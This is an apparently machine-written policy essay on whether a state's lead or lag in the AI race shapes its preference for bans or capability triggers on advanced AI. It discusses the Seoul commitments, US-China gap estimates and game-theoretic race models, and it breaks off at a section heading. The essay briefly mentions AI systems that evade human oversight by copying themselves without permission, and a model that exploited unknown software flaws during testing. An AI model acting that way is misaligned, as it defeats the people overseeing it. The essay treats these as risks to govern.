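# How a state's place in the AI race shapes its choice between bans and capability triggers

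## Bans, capability triggers and the order of the race

States that want to limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can choose between two designs. A prohibition forbids anyone to develop a class of AI, such as superintelligence, until stated conditions hold. A capability trigger lets development continue until a system shows a named dangerous capability, such as the ability to help an amateur build a biological weapon, and only then imposes a halt or some other duty. The designs differ most when evidence of a system's danger is missing or disputed, because development then stays stopped under a prohibition but continues under a trigger.

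A common hypothesis is that a state's place in the AI race shapes whether it prefers bans or capability triggers. On this view, the leading state resists bans because it has the most to lose from them, but accepts triggers as long as it expects to control them. States further back favour bans, which would keep the leader from pulling further ahead. The hypothesis is intuitive, but it combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false.

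### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, published its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The Statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep the result under control, and the public strongly supports it. The Statement has more than 70,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists signatories including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who once chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. They signed as individuals, and the Statement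 does not bind any government.

The preamble defines superintelligence as AI that would significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", while the press release uses "most cognitive tasks", a lower bar. Somebody would also have to decide when an ordinary training run has become an attempt at superintelligence, so a working ban needs a measurable threshold, much as a capability trigger does. Nor does the wording specify who would decide whether either exit condition has been met. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that names conditions under which the whole treaty lapses. He considers having a council of experts declare when the risk is low enough, but expects states to be wary of this because the council might weigh the risks differently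 from the governments it binds.

The Statement's rule is a prohibition in the sense used here because the developer has to wait for the evidence before starting. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, denies that it is "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Hardin quotes him as calling it a proposal to require adequate safety measures, which is a fair description of the exit terms.

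### The Seoul commitments

The best-documented trial of the trigger design is in two texts from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, which Britain and South Korea co-chaired. On 21 May sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, made voluntary commitments. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as copied in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, commits each company to setting thresholds above which it would regard a severe risk as intolerable and to checking how close its systems are to them. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company undertakes "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Home governments may give input "as appropriate", but the companies set the thresholds. They may define them by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use a system,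 so a Seoul threshold is a capability trigger only if the company defines it by capabilities.

A day later, ministers from 27 states and a representative of the European Union adopted the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify the thresholds at which risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. They singled out the dangers of systems that give meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, and of systems that evade human oversight, for instance by copying themselves without permission. The 27 states included the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. China attended the ministers' meetings but did not join the agreement, according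 to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

Two years later, common thresholds still existed only as research proposals. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, found that the companies had set their own thresholds ad hoc, with limited justification, and often relied on internal tests that outsiders cannot check. OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm to expect from it, so a model can cross OpenAI's "High" level and stay below Google DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026. Anterola and colleagues also tried to derive a shared minimum for biological risk but found the evidence too limited to support a number.

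Companies did somewhat better at keeping their own pledge to publish safety frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that the number of signatories had grown to twenty by November 2025, and that eight of them had published no framework, including all three Chinese companies (Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI). The signatories outside China without a framework include France's Mistral AI and the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running index by METR, which evaluates AI systems.

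The other companies' published policies vary a great deal. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. They allow that low scores may be natural in so young a field. Two of their other findings are more damaging for the trigger design. Most companies hedge the decision to pause with phrases like "may consider", and some commitments grew weaker in later versions without a clear reason. METR, cited by Anterola and colleagues, counted eight of twelve policies that state conditions for halting development. The other four have thresholds or safeguards of some kind but don't state a point at which development stops.

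In 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In most frameworks, crossing a threshold leads to tighter protection or restricted access, with a halt as the last resort. The frameworks have also begun to matter legally. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, and that a framework can help a company show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The Seoul summit therefore did produce triggers, but they are mostly national or private, and the developer wrote the terms.

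### Who leads, and by how much

The United States is the frontrunner. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single capability score, and by that measure every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a minimum of four and a maximum of fourteen. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025, scored 144.6, about the level that OpenAI's o4-mini had reached in April, while OpenAI's newest model that December scored 152. The scores are uncertain (the range for DeepSeek-V3.2 is 141 to 147), so they can't fix the lag to the week.

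China is therefore the laggard, a state that competes at the frontier but is behind the leader. Middle powers have economic or diplomatic weight but no developer level with the American and Chinese leaders. France has one of the stronger claims to such a developer, but in the same table a Mistral model released in May 2025 scored 135, while Alibaba's best model and OpenAI's o3, both released the month before, scored 139 and 147.

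The newest models in that table date from the end of 2025, and estimates made since then disagree. In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models and concluded that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that the agency probably has a political agenda, and that an independent index by Artificial Analysis showed a steady gap. In July Britain's AI Security Institute put the leading Chinese open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, as NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported. David Sacks, until recently the White House's lead adviser on AI, estimated the gap at six to nine months in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with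 U.S. safety debate* (2026).

One of the smallest figures, Epoch AI's four-month lag since January 2026, compares the best open-weight models with the best closed ones rather than China with the US, though many Chinese models are open-weight. Other estimates are percentages rather than lengths of time. Stanford's AI Index declared the gap "effectively closed" because the top American model led by 2.7 percent in March 2026, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent.

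The percentage gap between models depends heavily on the test, because strong models all score near the top of an easy one. In late November Artificial Analysis, which had just revised its index, gave the best public American model 65 points and the best Chinese one 47, a shortfall of 28 percent. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which reports those scores, also cites an Epoch AI estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag between two recent models. It suggests that the lag could grow to nine months because of tighter American rules on renting computing power to Chinese firms and better defences against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. American and Chinese developers differ much more in resources than in results. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax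 and Zhipu AI together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

The best estimate of the gap for late 2026 is probably six to nine months. It is less clear whether the gap is growing or shrinking, which may matter more for the position hypothesis than its size.

### Four claims inside the hypothesis

The hypothesis contains at least four claims:

1. Frontrunners resist prohibitions.
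2. Frontrunners accept triggers that they expect to control.
3. Laggards and middle powers prefer prohibitions to triggers.
4. Their motive is to freeze the gap.

American opposition to a text that forbids superintelligence by default would be evidence for claim 1, but only if the text also binds rivals. Much of the public argument is about stopping alone. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (recounted in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026). A government could accept that objection and still sign a mutual ban. The opposition also has to be specific to the leader. If China and France reject the same text, the American lead wouldn't explain the American refusal. The United States has led since 2023, while the presidency changed hands, so a sharp turn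 in American policy after an election would point to a cause other than its place in the race.

Claim 2 concerns both accepting capability triggers and controlling them. American support for the Seoul thresholds is consistent with acceptance, but it is weak evidence about control, because 26 other states joined the same plan and most of them have no frontier developer and little prospect of controlling anything. A better test would be a trigger that an outside body measures or enforces. Proposed treaty texts differ on this arrangement. If Washington accepted such a trigger, control could not have been its condition for accepting. The whole claim would fail if Washington refused every trigger, including those its own agencies would run.

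Claim 3 requires evidence that a state prefers one design, but a government that votes for a ban when no other text is available shows only that it can accept one. Stronger evidence would be a government that chose a ban when offered both designs, or held out for a ban when a trigger was available. China and the middle powers also need separate treatment, because they would give up very different things under a ban. A middle power without a contender would give up little, whereas China has companies in the race. Roussel and colleagues mention a plan by Alibaba's chief executive to pursue superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, and in one region of their game-theoretic model the leader pauses while the follower races. However, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear bent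 on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, Beijing would give up less under a ban than its place in the rankings suggests.

Motive is the hardest part to test. A freeze appeals to a state that expects to fall further behind, but it would lock a state that expects to catch up into second place. Chinese leaders should therefore want a freeze if they believe the American agency's account of a widening gap, but not if they believe the British agency's account. A prohibition on superintelligence would also probably not freeze anything at first. Development below the prohibited level could continue, and the follower could catch up once the leader reached the limit and had to wait. Finke notes that even a cap on the computing power used in training would leave room for progress through better data and algorithms.

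A state may support a ban for reasons other than holding back the leader. Its government may fear that humans will lose control of AI, or it may be following its voters. In a US poll that the Future of Life Institute released with the Statement, 64 percent wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Internal documents would help to separate these motives, as would a record showing that the state's support for bans rises and falls with the gap between it and the leader. The best public clue might be its position on the terms for lifting the ban. A state that mainly wants to hold the leader back has reason to oppose lifting the ban even when the safety evidence is good, whereas a state that fears loss of control should care chiefly about the evidence.

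### How much a speech, a vote, a signature or a costly act proves

Speeches are easy to make and are written for an audience. Donald Trump's claim that "We are leading China, and all others", quoted by Rendall and colleagues, shows how he wants Americans to see the race, but not which agreements he would sign. Speeches are still useful because governments explain their reasons in them, which the other kinds of evidence don't show. Reasons that embarrass the speaker deserve more credit than those that flatter him.

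A vote forces a government to take a recorded position on a fixed text, and observers can compare many states on the same day. But UN General Assembly resolutions generally do not bind the states that vote for them. A state can back a ban it knows the leading powers will never join, or simply vote with its bloc.

A signature is stronger evidence of commitment when failing to act on it has consequences. The eight companies that signed at Seoul but had no framework faced very few. Treaties are stronger, but Finke assumes that, without technical means to switch off each other's AI development, great powers that broke an AI agreement would risk mainly their reputation. A missing signature is even weaker evidence. China also stayed out of the Seoul Declaration, a separate and broader text, but signed the declaration at the Paris summit the following year (*From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). Its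 absence in 2024 may have had as much to do with the forum as with thresholds.

The best evidence of what a state is willing to give up is what it actually gives up, as when it halts a training run, lets foreign inspectors into a data centre or forgoes sales. But such acts still need interpreting. The US Department of Commerce has tightened its rules on how data centres lend computing capacity to Chinese customers, and Tom's Hardware reports that capacity in the region now exceeds demand. The US government evidently cares enough about the gap with China to let American chips stand idle. A government with that view could refuse a ban, or accept one that also bound China.

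## What formal models predict for leaders and followers

Whether a government that values its lead would still accept a mutual ban depends on how it weighs winning the race, losing it and a disaster that strikes everyone. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, assigns numbers to these outcomes and works out which choices are stable, meaning that no player would do better by changing its own choice alone. The models show which preferences follow from which assumptions, but not what Washington or Beijing wants. Some of the results pose problems for the position hypothesis.

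### Pausing and racing

The most relevant model is in the preprint by Roussel and colleagues, which dates from May 2026 and has not gone through peer review. Two of its seven authors list the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence, among their affiliations. In the model a frontrunner and a laggard each choose once whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Their payoffs depend on four quantities:

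- The capability gap, Δ, is 0 at parity and has no upper limit. It combines computing power, research progress and economic size, so it doesn't translate into months.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets 1, and a state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W. With W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is relative to the value of a safe win. If C is 2, losing control would be twice as bad as a safe win is good. Both states bear this cost, whichever of them caused it.
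- Technological uncertainty, σ, blurs the contest. The smaller it is, the more surely the more capable state wins.

Each state also has a safety level, s, which is 1 if it pauses and 0.85 if it races. A winner that raced therefore loses control 15 percent of the time. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on that scale.

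If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while its rival pauses gets a boost, B = (1 − s)/σ, which raises its chance of winning from P to P / (P + (1 − P)e^(−B)). For a state with safety level s and a rival with safety level r, the expected payoff is:

(chance of winning) × [s − (1 − s)C] + (chance of losing) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

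From this follows the cooperation threshold, the value of C above which a state would rather pause than race against a rival that is pausing. If Q stands for the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, the state pauses when:

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × Q − 1

When the rival races, the threshold is higher, and the state pauses only if C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × Q − 1.

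With W = 1, σ = 0.1 and a racing safety of 0.85, the boost is 1.5 and the cooperation threshold comes to 5.18 × Q − 1. At parity Q is 0.5 for both states. At a gap of 0.2 it is 0.12 for the frontrunner and 0.88 for the laggard, which gives these results:

| | Either state at parity | Frontrunner, gap of 0.2 | Laggard, gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses if its rival pauses | C above 1.59 | any C | C above 3.56 |
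| Pauses even if its rival races | C above 8.86 | C above 1.35 | C above 16.4 |

The frontrunner's cooperation threshold is −0.38, so it would pause even if losing control did it no harm beyond the lost prize. If both states pause, the frontrunner wins 88 percent of the time. Racing alone would raise that to 97 percent, but 15 percent of those wins would end in disaster, leaving an 82.5 percent chance of a safe win. The laggard has a 12 percent chance of winning if both pause and a 32 percent chance of a safe win if it races alone, so it will pause only if it considers disaster bad enough to outweigh the difference.

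Roussel and colleagues sort the stable outcomes into four "worlds". At parity, both states race if C is below 1.59 (Preemption). Between 1.59 and 8.86, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and each state does what it expects the other to do (Trust). Above 8.86, both pause regardless of what they expect (Safe Harmony). At a gap of 0.2, the Trust world disappears. Both states race if C is below 1.35. Between 1.35 and 3.56, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it (Subversion). Above 3.56, a mutual pause is the only stable outcome.

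A small gap is worse than no gap. At a gap of 0.1, a mutual race is the only stable outcome in the formulas for any C up to about 2.8, because the laggard already has a strong reason to cheat and the frontrunner isn't far enough ahead to tolerate cheating.

### What the result depends on

These figures conflict with two of the hypothesis's four claims. The frontrunner is the easier state to persuade, whereas claim 1 said that frontrunners resist prohibitions. The laggard holds out longest, and a wider gap makes it hold out longer, even though claim 3 said that laggards prefer prohibitions.

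The thresholds, though, show only when a state would keep to a ban if the other side did, not whether it would support one. A mutual pause gives each state the same odds of winning as a mutual race and removes the 15 percent risk, so both states prefer the pause at any C from zero upwards. In this model, Washington and Beijing would both sign a ban that neither could break. The gap between them determines which would be more tempted to break a ban if it could, and so whose compliance needs closer checking.

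The more serious problem is that a pause in this model doesn't stop anyone from building superintelligence. The two states' chances of winning always add up to one, so even if both pause, one of them still builds it, safely and without any loss from the delay. The frontrunner gives up almost nothing by pausing because it still expects to win, which it could not expect under a prohibition with no end date.

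Changing this assumption restores the hypothesis. Suppose, in a variant that Roussel and colleagues don't consider, that nobody wins under a ban and each state gets a payoff of 0.5, half the value of a safe win. At a gap of 0.2, a mutual race is worth 0.75 − 0.15C to the frontrunner and 0.10 − 0.15C to the laggard. The laggard therefore prefers the ban at any C, while the frontrunner prefers it only if C is above about 1.7. The 0.5 is arbitrary, but as long as the ban is worth the same to both states, the frontrunner will be harder to persuade. A leader's attitude to a ban should therefore depend heavily on whether it expects the ban to end with its lead intact.

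The thresholds are also sensitive to the other inputs. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the laggard's cooperation threshold from 3.56 to 1.57, and reducing W to 0.7 lowers it to 2.19. Cutting the risk from racing from 15 percent to 5 percent raises the threshold to 5.9 for the laggard and to 2.9 at parity. The figures are best read as a ranking of who is harder to persuade, and even the ranking depends on what a pause means.

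Roussel and colleagues acknowledge further limits. The states in their model move only once, whereas real governments can watch each other and respond. The model also has only two states, and the researchers expect that more contenders would leave less room for a pause. Both states know the size of the gap and agree on C. Most importantly for the choice between bans and triggers, a state can only race or pause. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a third option, in which development continues with more attention to safety, and guess that it would be rational under very specific circumstances. Without a similar option, the model can't test claim 2, that frontrunners accept triggers they expect to control.

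They argue that governments are coming to see C as higher, and cite opinion polls, the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 and the founding of national safety institutes. This is fairly weak evidence. A government can found a safety institute at little expense while believing that losing the race would be the worse outcome.

### Freezes and ceilings

The one-shot model takes the gap as given, but a rule on AI would itself change the gap, in a way that depends on the type of rule. As an illustration that comes from no published model, suppose the follower is seven months behind, which is close to the present gap, and both sides advance at the same speed. An immediate freeze on all frontier development would keep the gap at seven months for as long as the freeze lasted. A ceiling, meaning a level of capability that nobody may exceed, would let the follower catch up. If the leader reached the ceiling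 in month 12 and stopped, the follower would draw level in month 19.

The speeds need not be equal. In the table below, the gap is in months of progress at the leader's speed.

| Follower's speed | No agreement, after 24 months | Immediate freeze | Ceiling reached by the leader at month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of the leader's | 13 months behind | 7 months behind | level at about month 25 |
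| Same as the leader's | 7 months behind | 7 months behind | level at month 19 |
| A quarter faster | 1 month behind | 7 months behind | level at about month 15 |

The ceiling helps the follower in every row, but the freeze helps it only in the first, where it would otherwise have fallen further behind. The leader does better under the freeze, which preserves a lead that the ceiling would take away.

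A prohibition on superintelligence and a capability trigger that halts every developer at the same level are both ceilings. The motive in claim 4, freezing the gap, fits a general moratorium on frontier training much better than it fits either of them. A leader that cares about its lead should be wary of a trigger that halts development, unless it expects to decide when the trigger applies or to resume before the follower reaches the same level. If the halt ended at month 15, the leader would resume with a four-month lead. A trigger that only requires better safeguards would set it back less.

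The example leaves out some complications. A follower that learns by copying the leader's models may slow down once there are no new ones to copy. The follower also has to stop at the ceiling, or it takes the lead, so the leader would most need reliable verification when the follower caught up.

A leader might still choose to wait, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show with a continuous-time model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two developers each choose a speed between zero and full. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate slower than full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced developer stays at or below the threshold. Once that developer is above it, both face a risk of a disaster that ends all profits, and the risk generally grows with the distance above the threshold. Each developer's profits rise with its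 own capability and fall with its rival's.

One strategy they study, called pacing, closely resembles the ceiling example. The follower always races until it has caught up. The leader may push somewhat past the threshold, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. Whether this is stable depends on how dangerous racing is. With one set of values they use, neither side will keep to the threshold forever if the effective rate of disaster from racing is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, both pacing and all-out racing are stable. Above 1, all-out racing is no longer stable, because a leader would gain by easing off for a while even if its rival didn't.

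In the middle range, the leader's choice depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. In one worked case, a leader facing a rival that will never stop gets 0.3448 from racing at once and 0.3396 from waiting first, so it races. The same leader waits if it expects the follower to stop after catching up. The leader also needs to see what the follower has. If developers hide their internal models until release, pacing becomes harder to sustain, because a side that cheats can build a larger lead before the other reacts.

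This model is the closest of these to a capability trigger, because where the leader stops depends on capability relative to safety. Neither player controls the threshold, yet the leader sometimes gives up its lead because of it. That counts against the second half of claim 2, the idea that control is what makes a trigger acceptable. But the players are profit-maximising firms, and Fudenberg and Koh say only that the results might apply to the United States and China. Both players also know exactly where the threshold is, whereas no government knows this for AI safety today.

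### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

A common argument against any ban is that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state is better off racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did. Promises to stop can't fix this without enforcement.

The best-known early model, *Racing to the Precipice* by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), contains something similar. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each competitor has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Cutting safety improves a competitor's chances and pushes the others to do the same. Every competitor gets a payoff of zero in a disaster, which is no worse than losing a winner-takes-all race, so a competitor that expects to lose has little reason to fear a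 disaster. Much of the difference from Roussel and colleagues' model is that theirs allows a disaster to be worse than losing.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the AI race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They start from the assumption behind the case for racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But a system able to overpower the world's armies would also be the most dangerous one to lose control of, and a state about to build it would give its rivals a reason to attack first. The system would also give great power to whoever ran the project at home. If all this is true, a state would rather hold back as long as its rival does too. The race then has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual racing. Both sides prefer restraint, and each races only if it expects the other to.

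Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, read in the way their text requires, are 10 each for mutual restraint and 1 each for a mutual race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its victim 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one in nine chance that its rival will too. This low threshold is why they think verification could work even if it were far from perfect. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the state would need even odds. The conclusion therefore depends on how much better restraint is than racing, and the 10 is an illustration rather than an estimate.

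Neither player in this game is ahead. If Katzke and Futerman are right, a government's attitude to a ban should depend on how much it trusts the other side and how well it can monitor it, and much less on its rank. This is an alternative to the position hypothesis. Rank does enter their discussion of war, where they cite a series of war games in which the countries that were behind regularly attacked the leader. A follower can therefore attack as well as race or pause, and the threat of attack makes the lead less valuable.

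Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also dispute the prisoner's dilemma. They argue that advocates of racing overrate the prize and overlook that one state's racing makes its opponents more likely to race. According to Roussel and colleagues, a 2026 RAND report by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon combines the two dilemmas in one model. The model includes the returns that states earn from AI on the way to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work), and their beliefs about costs and how soon it will arrive. This seems sensible, since the same two governments could be in a prisoner's dilemma while they think the danger is remote and in a trust dilemma once they no longer do.

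*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the most pessimistic result. When the winner takes a large advantage, the players deploy early however large the shared catastrophe would be. A costly, irreversible and risky investment is normally worth delaying, but the fear of coming second reduces the value of waiting. A state's restraint also does little for its own safety if a rival will deploy anyway and the disaster would hit both. The same logic explains why Roussel and colleagues' model has high thresholds for pausing against a racing rival, up to 16.4 for the laggard.

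Good information about a rival can help or hurt, depending on what it is about. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study an earlier model in which a developer that stops can never restart. They find that when the risk is high, each side wants to stop if and only if the other does. Both stop in time if each can immediately see that the other has stopped, but if detection is too slow, there are stable outcomes in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If each side thinks its rival is likely enough to be a fanatic who will never stop, every stable outcome ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, faster detection can backfire at first, because it tempts each side to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

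Roussel and colleagues report that in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, knowing too much about a rival's progress makes catastrophe more likely. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, addresses the same problem by asking how states invest in safety when they are unsure of each other's capabilities. A ban mostly requires knowing that the other side has stopped, which is helpful information. A capability trigger also requires somebody to measure how close each side is to the threshold, and if the rival learns the results, they could encourage the sprint the trigger is meant to prevent.

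### Paying the follower to stay out

A leader could also share some of its discoveries in return for the follower giving up the most dangerous line of research. Stafford and Trager (2022) model a race with this exchange in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civilian nuclear power while they forgo nuclear weapons.

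Money would not work as well as shared technology. If the leader paid the laggard in instalments, it would stop paying once it was too far ahead for the laggard to catch up. The laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. If the leader paid everything at once, the laggard could take the money and race. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to re-enter the race, and that threat gives the leader a reason to keep its side of the deal. Stafford and Trager find that such bargains can hold even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

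The position hypothesis leaves out the size of the gap, which affects whether the leader and the laggard can reach a deal. If everyday advances in AI bring only small benefits, the leader can persuade the laggard not to compete as long as the laggard is far enough behind. If those benefits are larger and the prize for coming first is also large, the laggard has to be close enough to force the leader to make a deal. The bargain therefore works only when the gap is neither too small nor too large if the rewards for the winner are high.

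On this account, the laggard wants technology in return for accepting a ban, rather than the ban for its own sake, and it wants that technology to narrow the gap that the leader wants to keep. A laggard that demanded access to chips or models in return for restraint would be behaving as Stafford and Trager expect, as would a leader that refused because the laggard had fallen too far behind to threaten it.

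### Relative gains and shared losses

The leader's reluctance to share has a long history in international relations theory. Realists, among them the political scientist Joseph Grieco, argue that states don't judge an agreement only by what they gain from it themselves. There is no world government to protect them, and a partner that gains more today may use its advantage against them later. A simple way to write this is:

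U = V − k(R − V)

Here V is the state's own gain, R is its rival's gain, and k is how much the state minds the difference. If k is 0, the state accepts any deal that leaves it better off. If k is 2, it turns down a deal that gives it 3 and its rival 5, because 3 − 2 × (5 − 3) = −1.

This explains why a leader in the ceiling example might refuse a rule that would make it safer. Both sides gain the same safety, but the follower also gains seven months. The objection doesn't apply to a freeze as long as the two sides are advancing at the same speed. Relative gains therefore support claim 1 for a ban on superintelligence, which works as a ceiling, but they count equally against a trigger that halts everyone at the same level.

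The usual reply is that extinction is a loss to everyone. If both sides lose the same amount, the difference between their losses is zero, and k has no effect, however large it is. Nathan Sears, whom Katzke and Futerman quote, argues in realist terms that there can be no states without people, so a threat to humanity's existence threatens every state's survival. Rendall and colleagues add that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligence. They see this as a reason to give away solutions to the control problem, much as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

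Katzke and Futerman accept Sears's premise but not his conclusion, because a state may face a more likely threat from its rival. They imagine that the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also estimates a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival would go ahead. Rendall and colleagues quote a similar warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind.

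An agreement could reverse the American choice in this example by lowering the chance of a Chinese breakthrough below 10 percent. The laggard faces a harder problem because the frontrunner is likely to build superintelligence whether or not the laggard holds back. Holding back alone would therefore do little to help the laggard survive, but a rule that stopped the frontrunner could help a great deal.

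## Who would define, measure and pull a capability trigger

A capability trigger stops the frontrunner only if somebody defines the dangerous capability, tests systems for it, verifies the results and orders the halt. According to claim 2, frontrunners accept triggers when they expect to control these four steps. American companies now carry out all four for their own models. This gives the US government an advantage over other governments, but it has to use that advantage through firms it doesn't own.

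### Naming the capability

Much of the control over a trigger lies in its wording. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model has "Critical" cyber capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Lawyers could argue for months over "many", "hardened" and "novel". A developer that has tested an unreleased model knows, unlike its rivals, which interpretations the model would meet.

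Whoever defines a capability trigger can also change it. The February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set a threshold for AI that automates research, which a model would cross if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April Anthropic specified that it meant progress in overall AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Under the July version, a model does not cross the threshold if progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Both changes are defensible, but Anthropic made them alone, and it is the company that the threshold binds.

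A treaty could fix the trigger's wording and require every party's consent to amend it. Finke points out that nobody has yet specified capability levels in a way that would withstand attempts to evade them. He also expects disputes over which capabilities are too economically valuable to restrict, and a frontrunner has the most products at stake in those disputes.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Its draft treaty shifts the burden of proof by presuming that any unauthorised development above set limits aims at superintelligence, so nobody has to prove that a particular system meets that definition.

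### Testing for it

The developer has the unreleased model, the computing power to run it at length and the staff who know how to draw out its full abilities. Their skill matters because a weak test can make a capable model look harmless. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. An outside inspector with less experience of the model could miss more.

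Tests also quickly become too easy for strong models. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material in training, so it wrote and ran a new test itself, using 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking that test.

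When test scores don't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, somebody has to use judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the automated-research threshold then in force. It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

An outside body could narrow the developer's advantage if it had access to unreleased models with their safeguards off, its own computing budget and secret test questions. Classified knowledge is harder to share, because a government that tests a model against secret weapons designs or software flaws can't show a rival the questions and may not want to reveal the score. OpenAI promised in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) to work with "relevant government agencies" on testing Astra, but didn't name them.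 If those agencies are mostly American, the US government will learn things about frontier models that other governments won't.

Even a perfect test would detect a dangerous capability only after the model exists. Scher and colleagues would prefer limits based on capability, but they argue that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control how people use it as well as halt further training. The frontrunner will usually be the first to have such a model, so it would benefit from a trigger that stopped everyone at that point but let it keep the model.

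### Verifying the result

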